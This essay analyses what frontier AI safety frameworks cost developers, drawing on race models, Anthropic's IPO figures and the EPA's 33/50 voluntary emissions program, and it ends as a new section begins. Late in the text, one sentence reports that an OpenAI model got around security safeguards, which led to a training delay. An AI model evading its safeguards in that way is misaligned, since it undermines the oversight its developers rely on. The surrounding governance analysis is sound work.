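# What safety measures cost frontier AI developers, and which voluntary commitments survive competition

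## Safety frameworks, voluntary commitments and the costs they impose

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The frontier moves with every new model, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that only a handful of companies can be at it at any given time. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard the models that have them, and in some cases to stop when they cannot make a model safe. Most of these promises cost something to keep. Whether firms keep such promises once the cost rises is an old question in environmental policy, where governments and trade associations have run voluntary schemes for decades.

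Self-regulation means rules that a firm or an industry sets for itself and is not legally required to follow. Schuett and colleagues use the term for developers' own capability tests, safety policies and industry bodies. Environmental policy researchers use the term "voluntary programs", which Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, defines as policies that firms adopt without any legal requirement. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* separates unilateral pledges, where a firm or its trade association chooses the target, from public programs, where firms agree to terms written by a government agency. A developer's own safety policy is a unilateral pledge. The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024 are closer to public programs. Bengio, Clare and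 colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make parts of it compulsory.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since made the same promise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

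The core rule of most frameworks is that a developer must have a stated level of protection in place once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices, people with only basic relevant training, make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI runs evaluations to check this, and it has to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. At a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

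Safeguards are technical or access measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal. Many developers rely on classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Security protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's screening. If the developer cannot put these protections in place, the conditions for halting apply. The developer also promises to report on all this to its board, outside reviewers or the public.

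| Element | What the developer promises | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the levels of ability that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | To test at set points, such as before release | 9 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not understate the model's abilities | 7 |
| Deployment safeguards | To limit misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
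| Weight security | To keep unauthorized people from the weights | 11 |
| Halting deployment | To hold back a model that lacks adequate protection | 9 |
| Halting development | To stop building such a model | 8 |
| Accountability | To set up internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the policy over time | 12 |

METR's counts in the table suggest that companies promise oversight and revision more readily than a halt. However, the rarest element is full elicitation, which costs far less than stopping a training run. The counts also cover only what companies wrote down, and they are now dated. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports, dropped its commitment to pause.

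How a safety framework is worded matters as much as whether it exists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%; a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 54%. Some of the shortfall arises because AI is a younger field than those the criteria came from. A more awkward finding is that most companies qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise.

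Thresholds have also turned out to be blurry. In announcing the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. A less cautious company could have taken the same results as a reason to delay the safeguards and their cost.

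### Five kinds of cost

AI researchers call the extra cost of making a model behave as intended an "alignment tax". In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, splits it into lost performance, development expense and time to release. A somewhat finer division is more useful for the promises in a safety framework.

Developers have to pay staff to write and run safety tests and to build safeguards. Leike roughly guesses that turning GPT-3, an early language model, into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions, cost between 5 and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. That covered researchers, code, hired human raters and some computing. Most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, although a more expensive model justifies a larger safety team.

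A safeguard that runs on every request uses processors that could be serving customers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the classifiers against biological misuse account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of the company's models. Lost performance can also be measured as extra computing. If the safer model needs T% more computing to match the unaligned model's score, Leike calls that a T% tax. A model that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax.

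Safeguards can annoy or drive away customers when they block harmless requests. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and the less restricted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney attracted more users. Leike, who gives this example, warns that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may explain only part of the gap.

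**Delay.** Tests and fixes take time. For GPT-3, the process from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could do it in three by reusing code and data. He did not expect the saving to last, since more capable models will need methods that don't exist yet.

Meta's framework contains the plainest commitment to give up a product or a training run. Under it, Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. Meta then loses what it has spent on the model and whatever the model would have earned.

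Closer competition raises the cost of delaying or abandoning a model, but has little effect on the cost of staff and computing. Testers draw the same salaries and a classifier uses the same processors whether the nearest rival is a year behind or a week. Even a monopolist that delays a release loses the sales it would have made in the meantime. A developer with close rivals also loses ground to them, and customers, investors and researchers may move to whichever company is ahead. Abandoning a model has the same effect as delaying it indefinitely.

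The loss of customers is an intermediate case. Leike argues that where rivals sell equally capable models and customers can easily switch, even a 10% loss of performance from safety measures could be prohibitive. Still, a developer loses business only in the uses that the safeguard impairs, and it can reduce that loss by making the safeguard more accurate. A company that has promised to hold a model back does not have that option.

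How quickly a developer's losses grow with delay depends on the kind of race. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. In one of its scenarios, a single AI system improves so fast that whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AI spreads through the economy over decades, being first hardly matters, and a permanent 5% increase in running costs could do more damage than a few months' delay. Developers who believe they are in the first kind of race will find a pause nearly impossible to accept, though what they would actually lose has to be measured separately.

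### The claim and three rival accounts

Free-riding is a familiar weakness of voluntary programs. Delmas and Keller (2005) describe it as benefiting from what others do without sharing the cost, and note that most programs have no explicit sanction against it. An AI company would be free-riding if it published a framework, gained the reputation or the regulators' goodwill, and skimped on the tests.

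*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary program as a club whose members share a brand. Only members can use the brand, and one member's use of it takes nothing from another's, so a firm has a reason to join and, once inside, a reason to shirk. Outsiders who care about the environment value membership more when standards are tougher, but fewer firms will accept the cost of joining. Audits, disclosure and penalties curb shirking but also cost money. According to *Calling All Volunteers*, a survey chapter on environmental self-regulation, most programs lack the monitoring and enforcement needed to limit free-riding.

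This leads to the claim under test, that firms keep the commitments that are cheap or profitable and abandon those that are costly. Leike expects this of AI companies. He argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces common standards. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push developers into spending too little on safety, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Even at the 5% he cites, Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had kept them.

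A simple inequality helps to show where the disagreement lies. A firm keeps a commitment as long as

R + P > C

where R is what customers, staff and investors give it in return, P is the penalty from regulators or the public that it avoids by keeping its word, and C is the cost. The claim assumes that R and P are small for most safety measures, so that C decides.

Some writers think R is larger than that. Potoski and Prakash hold that firms will pay for public benefits when the people they deal with reward them, though they add that those people may not follow through. One explanation that Lyon lists for voluntary environmental action, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, is that cutting pollution also cuts waste, so the firm gains twice. The nearest equivalent in AI is Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which competitors have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Some evidence supports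 this hope. When OpenAI had human raters compare answers to prompts from its playground, a web page for trying out its models, the raters on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the learned numbers in a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions, so the result does not carry over to a filter that refuses customers' requests, and Leike himself notes that it leaves out content restrictions.

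Others emphasize P. Innes and Sam (2008) studied an American program to cut toxic emissions and found that firms acted to head off regulation. They found no evidence that "green marketing" motivated the firms. If they are right, firms may keep a costly promise for years while the threat of regulation is credible, then drop even an inexpensive one when the threat goes away. Aviation and nuclear power may offer a more hopeful precedent. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, credit industry consortia with a key part in making both industries safer. Both also have regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, so it is hard to say how much the consortia would have achieved alone.

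The third rival view is that firms do drop costly restraint, but that this is not a failing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made a similar case to Time magazine, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, also argued for the change to the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its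 promises.

The argument against lone restraint is serious, but it assumes that a company is safer than whoever would overtake it, which each company will be inclined to believe about itself. The argument is also very convenient, since a firm that cared only about money would drop the same promises and could give the same reasons.

### What would count as evidence

Testing whether a commitment survives competition requires knowing at least roughly what it costs, when that cost rose, and what the firm then did. For many well-known promises, the cost has never risen. A pledge to pause under conditions that have never arisen has cost nothing so far, so its survival is weak evidence that it would withstand competition. Other promises are too vague for anyone to identify a clear breach. Stelling and colleagues add that companies have sometimes weakened their frameworks without a change log or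 a stated reason, which makes it hard to tell honest revision from retreat.

Comparing a program's members with outsiders can also mislead because of selection effects, which are differences that existed before anyone joined. If members of a pollution scheme emit 20% less than other firms, but already did so the year before it began, the scheme has had no measurable effect. A single average for all members can also hide differences between early and late joiners. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* found substantive cooperation more likely among firms that joined an agreement at the start, and symbolic cooperation or free-riding more likely among late joiners. There are too few frontier AI developers for averages to be useful anyway. Anthropic credits its framework with driving the development of its classifiers, and it may be right, but nobody can observe what the company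 would have done without the framework.

The accounts lead to different predictions. If customers reward safety, a firm should keep an expensive safeguard and advertise it, even without pressure from regulators. If outside pressure determines whether commitments last, they should weaken when the political threat recedes, even if their cost has not changed. The argument that restraint is harmful when a company acts alone is the hardest to tell apart from plain cost-cutting, since both predict that a company will abandon a unilateral pause. The predictions differ once rivals accept the same limit. A company that gave up a pause because acting alone was harmful should then resume it, even when it is in the lead and has the most to lose by stopping.

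## The value of staying at the frontier, and how race models weigh it against safety

A developer's competitive stakes are the revenue, talent, investment and influence it expects to lose if it falls behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. A six-week delay therefore takes up most of a typical stay in first place. But so few companies are at the frontier that some must have lost the lead and regained it. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, further reduce the value of a lead because a developer can charge extra for an ability only until a free model has it.

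### What a lead earns

Anthropic filed publicly for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone.

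That was 45% more than in the second quarter, a slowdown from the almost 150% growth that the same figures imply for the quarter before. Mowshowitz mainly blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several of its releases, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that demand is weaker in the summer, so falling behind may not explain the whole slowdown. Still, the figures suggest that a company that falls behind for a few months grows more slowly but keeps most of its customers.

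Customers can leave quickly, though. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic's costs are much harder to cut. It spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure in those six months, and has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totaling roughly $270 billion over the coming years. It owes most of that however little computing it uses.

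A short delay would not bankrupt Anthropic. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. More is at stake in investors' expectations for the company's future. People familiar with the matter told Mint that they expected a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Some investors had lowered their estimate from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). That $500 billion drop is about 30 times the company's revenue for the first half of the year.

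### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic presents itself as the safety-first developer and has grown very quickly. This could be because business customers pay for safety or because they like its models. The slowdown in the third quarter fits the second explanation better, since Anthropic kept its reputation for caution but lost ground on quality.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers broke commercial rules unrelated to safety. But stricter enforcement does cost sales, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how much this will affect its growth.

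Customers may punish a developer for a safety failure even if they wouldn't pay extra for a safer product. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic tells investors that mishandling safety could damage its brand and its business. This is weak evidence of what customers want, because companies about to go public list almost every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

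Investors may pay less for a cautious company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Investors would have limited power to change the company's course, because under the share structure in Anthropic's *S-1*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general voting power and an independent trust can elect most of the board. But investors can still decline to buy shares in its next offering, which matters because its computing bills are so large.

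### When a firm keeps its word

The earlier inequality set the reward for keeping a commitment (R) plus the penalty avoided (P) against its cost (C). The cost has two parts, and a firm keeps its word only if

D + q × V ≤ R + P

D is the commitment's direct cost in staff, computing and lost sales. V is the value of the firm's competitive position, and q is how much the commitment raises the chance of losing that position. A classifier mostly adds to D. A pause also adds to D but mainly raises q.

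Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between running a classifier for a year and delaying one new model by six weeks. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Revenue stays at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, and computing still takes 55% of it.
- The classifier uses 5% of all computing. Amodei gave a figure close to this for the running costs of some models, so applying it to everything, including training, overstates the cost.
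- The classifier drives away no customers.
- The new model would raise revenue by 45%, and the company loses six weeks of that increase for good.
- Losing its position would cost the company $500 billion, the same as the recent fall in some investors' valuations.

| Cost | Classifier for one year | One six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost (D) | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Lost position (q × V), if q is 1 percentage point | None assumed | $5 billion |
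| Lost position (q × V), if q is 5 percentage points | None assumed | $25 billion |

The direct cost of the delay is $3.5 billion in lost revenue, less the cost of the computing that the company would have needed to earn it. On direct costs alone, the delay is slightly cheaper than the classifier, but it becomes more expensive if it raises the chance of losing the company's position by even a tenth of a percentage point. With an increase of one percentage point, the total cost of the delay is $6.6 billion, or about a tenth of a year's revenue, and R and P together would have to be at least that large.

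Idle computing could add to the cost. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Six weeks of that capacity would cost $4.3 billion. A company that pauses one training run will probably find another use for the processors, so it should waste much less than that.

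Nobody has measured q. Because the lead changes frequently, a six-week delay will probably often lose a developer first place, but the loss is probably temporary and worth far less than $500 billion. A delay could be as expensive as the table suggests only if it risked dropping the company out of the leading group for good.

Some safety measures protect the company's position as well as the public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month in 2026 to better protect its technology from theft. If theft of the weights would cost the company $500 billion, a delay that made it one percentage point less likely would be worth $5 billion to Anthropic itself. Developers should therefore find it easier to keep promises about weight security than promises to protect outsiders from a misused model.

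### Racing to the precipice

The value of q in the example is a guess, but game theorists derive it from what rivals do. The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, and its s is also the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking more risk.

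A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1 a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that every team knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team overtakes if

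s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader cuts safety only because a rival is close behind, so it chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level at which nobody wants to overtake it, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader sets safety at 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is half as strong, it sets safety at 0.4.

Adding teams narrows the average gap between the best and second-best teams, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

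The model's most surprising result is that information also makes the race more dangerous. If teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne). With two teams and the same values as before, the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. A leader that knows a rival is right behind it cuts safety almost to nothing, while teams that can't see the gap choose a middling level. Taken at face value, this is an argument against publishing capability test results.

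The conclusion depends on each team choosing its safety level once, so no team can see a rival reduce safety and respond. In a single round, information can only help a team judge how much safety it has to give up to win.

### Why firms race at a loss

A 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also treats the race as a single choice, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The firms believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain an enormous prize and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the economists find that as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the race gets faster and the chance of catastrophe rises.

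Firms may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Suppose that other firms' racing already carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a company values at −100. If the company joins, the chance rises to 22%, but it gets a 10% chance of a prize worth 50. The expected value of joining is 5 − 22, or −17, compared with −20 for staying out, so the company joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced. This may explain why executives who warn of disaster keep building the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

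A promise is more useful in this model than in the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears. If one company can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly, their best response is to slow down too. That lowers q in the inequality, which offsets part of what the company loses by slowing down. But rivals have little reason to believe a company will slow down if it says in its framework only that it "may consider" a pause.

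The economists are more cautious about limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing the race. When there are few competitors, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on both safety and speed. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also make private developers more careful.

### When a leader pauses

AI companies release new models every few months, so the assumption that firms choose only once is hard to defend. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop it in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms develop capability at speeds between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), which they can change at any moment. Safety, meaning alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level of safety. Once capability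 exceeds safety, the risk is positive and does not fall as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A earns profits proportional to exp(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Firms care only about profit, and development itself costs nothing.

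The result depends on the "effective hazard" h, the constant risk of disaster that would make a race from the safety boundary exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does. There are two cutoffs:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace forever, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If h lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

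Two firms that race together gain (1 − g) more capability per unit of time than two firms that keep to the speed of safety. Each extra unit is worth only α − β to a firm, because its rival advances too. If the danger outweighs that gain, both prefer going slowly together. But if the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses the full α on each unit it forgoes, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The danger must therefore be greater for a firm to slow down alone.

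When one firm is ahead and the danger is high enough, the follower races to catch up. The leader may first race to a chosen distance beyond the point safety work has reached, then pause until either its rival or safety work catches up. Both firms eventually advance at the pace of safety work. If safety work is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with a hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 given by α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The leader starts exactly at the safety boundary with a small lead. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader does well to wait. If the rival races throughout, a temporary slowdown earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, against 0.3448 from racing at once. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing firm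 would still abandon the slowdown. Whether the firms race therefore depends on what each expects the other to do, even when the technology and the danger are the same.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth while waiting for it. Greater patience also helps because the worst dangers of a race come late.

Hidden progress makes cooperation harder when risk is in the middle range. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a lag L, it can race secretly and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. Beyond a certain lag, that lead is worth more than continued cooperation, and pacing breaks down. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

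*Racing to the Precipice* implies the opposite about information. Its teams choose only once, so knowing a rival's position tells them how far to cut safety. If teams can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them react when a rival accelerates, and the rival is less likely to accelerate because it expects that reaction. This second account is more realistic because developers often change their plans. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms see each other's deployed capabilities perfectly and know the exact level of safety. Real developers struggle to determine whether even their own models are dangerous, as the biology tests in the previous section showed.

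### Pledges with punishment

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty for defecting is a race. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study promises that carry a specific penalty if broken. Two developers play many rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they tie. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned.

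The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. At s = 1.5, unsafe development is better for the two developers as a group if the chance of disaster is below 33%, because they finish sooner. Above 78%, safe development spreads without intervention. Between those levels, the developers would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behavior spreads because developers copy whoever earns more.

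Punishing all unsafe behavior helps in the middle range but also suppresses risks that are worth taking in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety. A promise takes effect only if both sides agree. A developer that declines may take risks without penalty, but one that promises and then cheats is slowed down, either by its partner's retaliation or by an outside institution. Retaliating also slows the partner down. Some developers free-ride by promising safety with no intention of keeping their word, and others by keeping it but leaving the punishment to someone else. Han and colleagues find that pledges backed by either kind of sanction lead to good outcomes at every level of risk they consider for a short race.

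"Good" here refers to the developers' own payoffs. In the model, a disaster destroys the profits of the firm that took the risk and harms nobody else, so the model can't determine how much risk the public should accept. It does show how much the results depend on P.

Punishment by rivals also faces a legal obstacle in the United States. An agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a restriction of output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating even lawfully. Sanctions from a regulator would avoid most of this problem.

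### Which assumptions fit the market

The market data give little support to the idea of a single decisive prize, which *Racing to the Precipice*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all assume in some form. Seventeen changes of lead are hard to reconcile with a race that ends when one company gets in front. Anthropic's revenue also grew while its models were falling behind rivals'. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rivals', describes the present market better.

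Developers may still act as though the prize were decisive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

The assumption that a disaster would hurt every developer has better support. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This counts against Han and colleagues' assumption that only the careless firm is harmed. But such a backlash would be much less severe than an event that permanently ends all profits. After a moderate scandal, a careful company might gain customers from a careless one, which would weaken the shared interest in restraint that pacing depends on.

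Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that development is free, although computing takes more than half of Anthropic's revenue. The assumption is closer to the truth than that figure suggests, because much of the spending is committed in advance and a company that pauses saves little. The model also includes only two firms, which is a more serious simplification. With several companies near the frontier, each has to trust all the others, and any one of them can restart the race.

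The assumption with the least evidence is that restraint by one company leads others to slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, and OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits the same day (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Publishing a proposal is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying training. OpenAI had already delayed training in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards, but that incident would have been a reason to stop even without a rival.

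## The 33/50 program: voluntary cuts in toxic emissions, 1991 to 1995

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by more than the law required. It wanted total releases to fall from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Innes and Sam report that the EPA invited 10,167 firms and that 1,294, about one in eight, joined. But the members were mostly large and produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

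A firm that joined the 33/50 program had to file a plan for reducing its emissions, and more than 82% of members named a specific target, but the EPA could not enforce any of this. A firm could refuse to join, or drop out later, without penalty (Vidovic and Khanna 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*). Members got certificates, a mention in the EPA's annual reports and some technical advice.

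Companies had to report their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of about 320 chemicals, whether or not they joined the 33/50 program. Economists can therefore compare members with non-members without relying on what the members chose to disclose.

### Cuts that had other causes

According to the EPA, releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a preliminary draft by Bi and Khanna (2008), reports a 55% fall by 1995, but 28% of that fall had happened by 1991, before the program could have had much effect. Releases were by then about 15% below their 1988 level, almost halfway to the EPA's first target.

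Because the EPA measured cuts from 1988, a firm could join and take credit for cuts it had already made, and critics suspected that many did. Innes and Sam's data suggest otherwise. Between 1988 and 1990, the firms that later joined cut their releases by 18.5%, compared with 35.5% for those that stayed out.

The law also required some of the cuts. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and governments were phasing them out by 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. Bi and Khanna report that these two made up about 14% of releases in 1988 and fell by 86% during the program, compared with 40% for the other 15. The two account for roughly a quarter of the total cut.

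Leaving them out reduces the fall between 1990 and 1996 from 52% to 45%, according to Innes and Sam. That is still much more than the 25% fall in the register's chemicals outside the program. But Congress had classified the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and firms could expect strict standards for them from 2000. Some firms would probably have started cutting early even without the EPA's letters.

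### Whether membership made a difference

All of these causes affected both members and non-members, so the obvious test is to compare the two groups. The result depends heavily on which firms a researcher includes.

| Firms compared | Cut by members | Cut by non-members | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting firms, 1990–96 | 59.3% | 42.9% | Innes and Sam |
| Average manufacturer in a sample of 212, 1991–95 | 50.4% | 33.9% | Innes and Sam |
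| All firms in the EPA's data, 1991–95 | 41.8% | 30.4% | Vidovic and Khanna |
| 368 publicly traded firms, 1991–95 | 42.4% | 43.6% | Vidovic and Khanna |

Members also differed from other firms before they joined, which is the selection problem described earlier. To address it, most researchers first estimate how likely each firm was to join, given its size, past emissions and record with regulators. They then use that estimate to separate the effect of membership from the effect of those earlier differences.

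Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that membership reduced releases significantly, by an amount that Innes and Sam put at less than 19%. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups. The effect of membership disappeared once they accounted for cuts that firms had made before the program and for the general downward trend in releases.

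Innes and Sam also allowed for both and reached the opposite conclusion. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that membership reduced emissions by more than 45% of the members' 1990 level. Between 70 and 85% of that effect came in 1992, the first full year. Such a quick response suggests that members either had easy cuts available or already planned to make them. If they already had plans, some of the cuts would have happened without the program, and the statistical correction accounts for this only if it correctly models the decision to join.

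In a 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna compared factories instead of companies. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its factories took part, and some factories made their own commitments. The study found that, of 2,034 factories belonging to 197 member companies, the 126 with their own commitments did not cut emissions significantly more than the rest. But a company that took its commitment seriously could have made cuts at any of its factories, including those without their own commitments, so the result is better evidence about the effect of factory commitments than about the effect of company membership.

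Leaving out the two ozone chemicals does not settle the dispute either. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded them and, according to Bi and Khanna, found significant reductions in some industries but not others. Resources, apparently describing the same study, reports that membership led to higher emissions. Bi and Khanna analyzed 12,463 factories and found that participants' emissions fell at an annual rate 35% higher than other factories'. The effect extended beyond the two ozone chemicals. Factories that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did not significantly reduce their releases.

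The evidence as a whole suggests that membership led at least some early joiners to cut emissions more than they otherwise would have, but it doesn't support crediting the program with the full 50% reduction.

### Inspections and the threat of new laws

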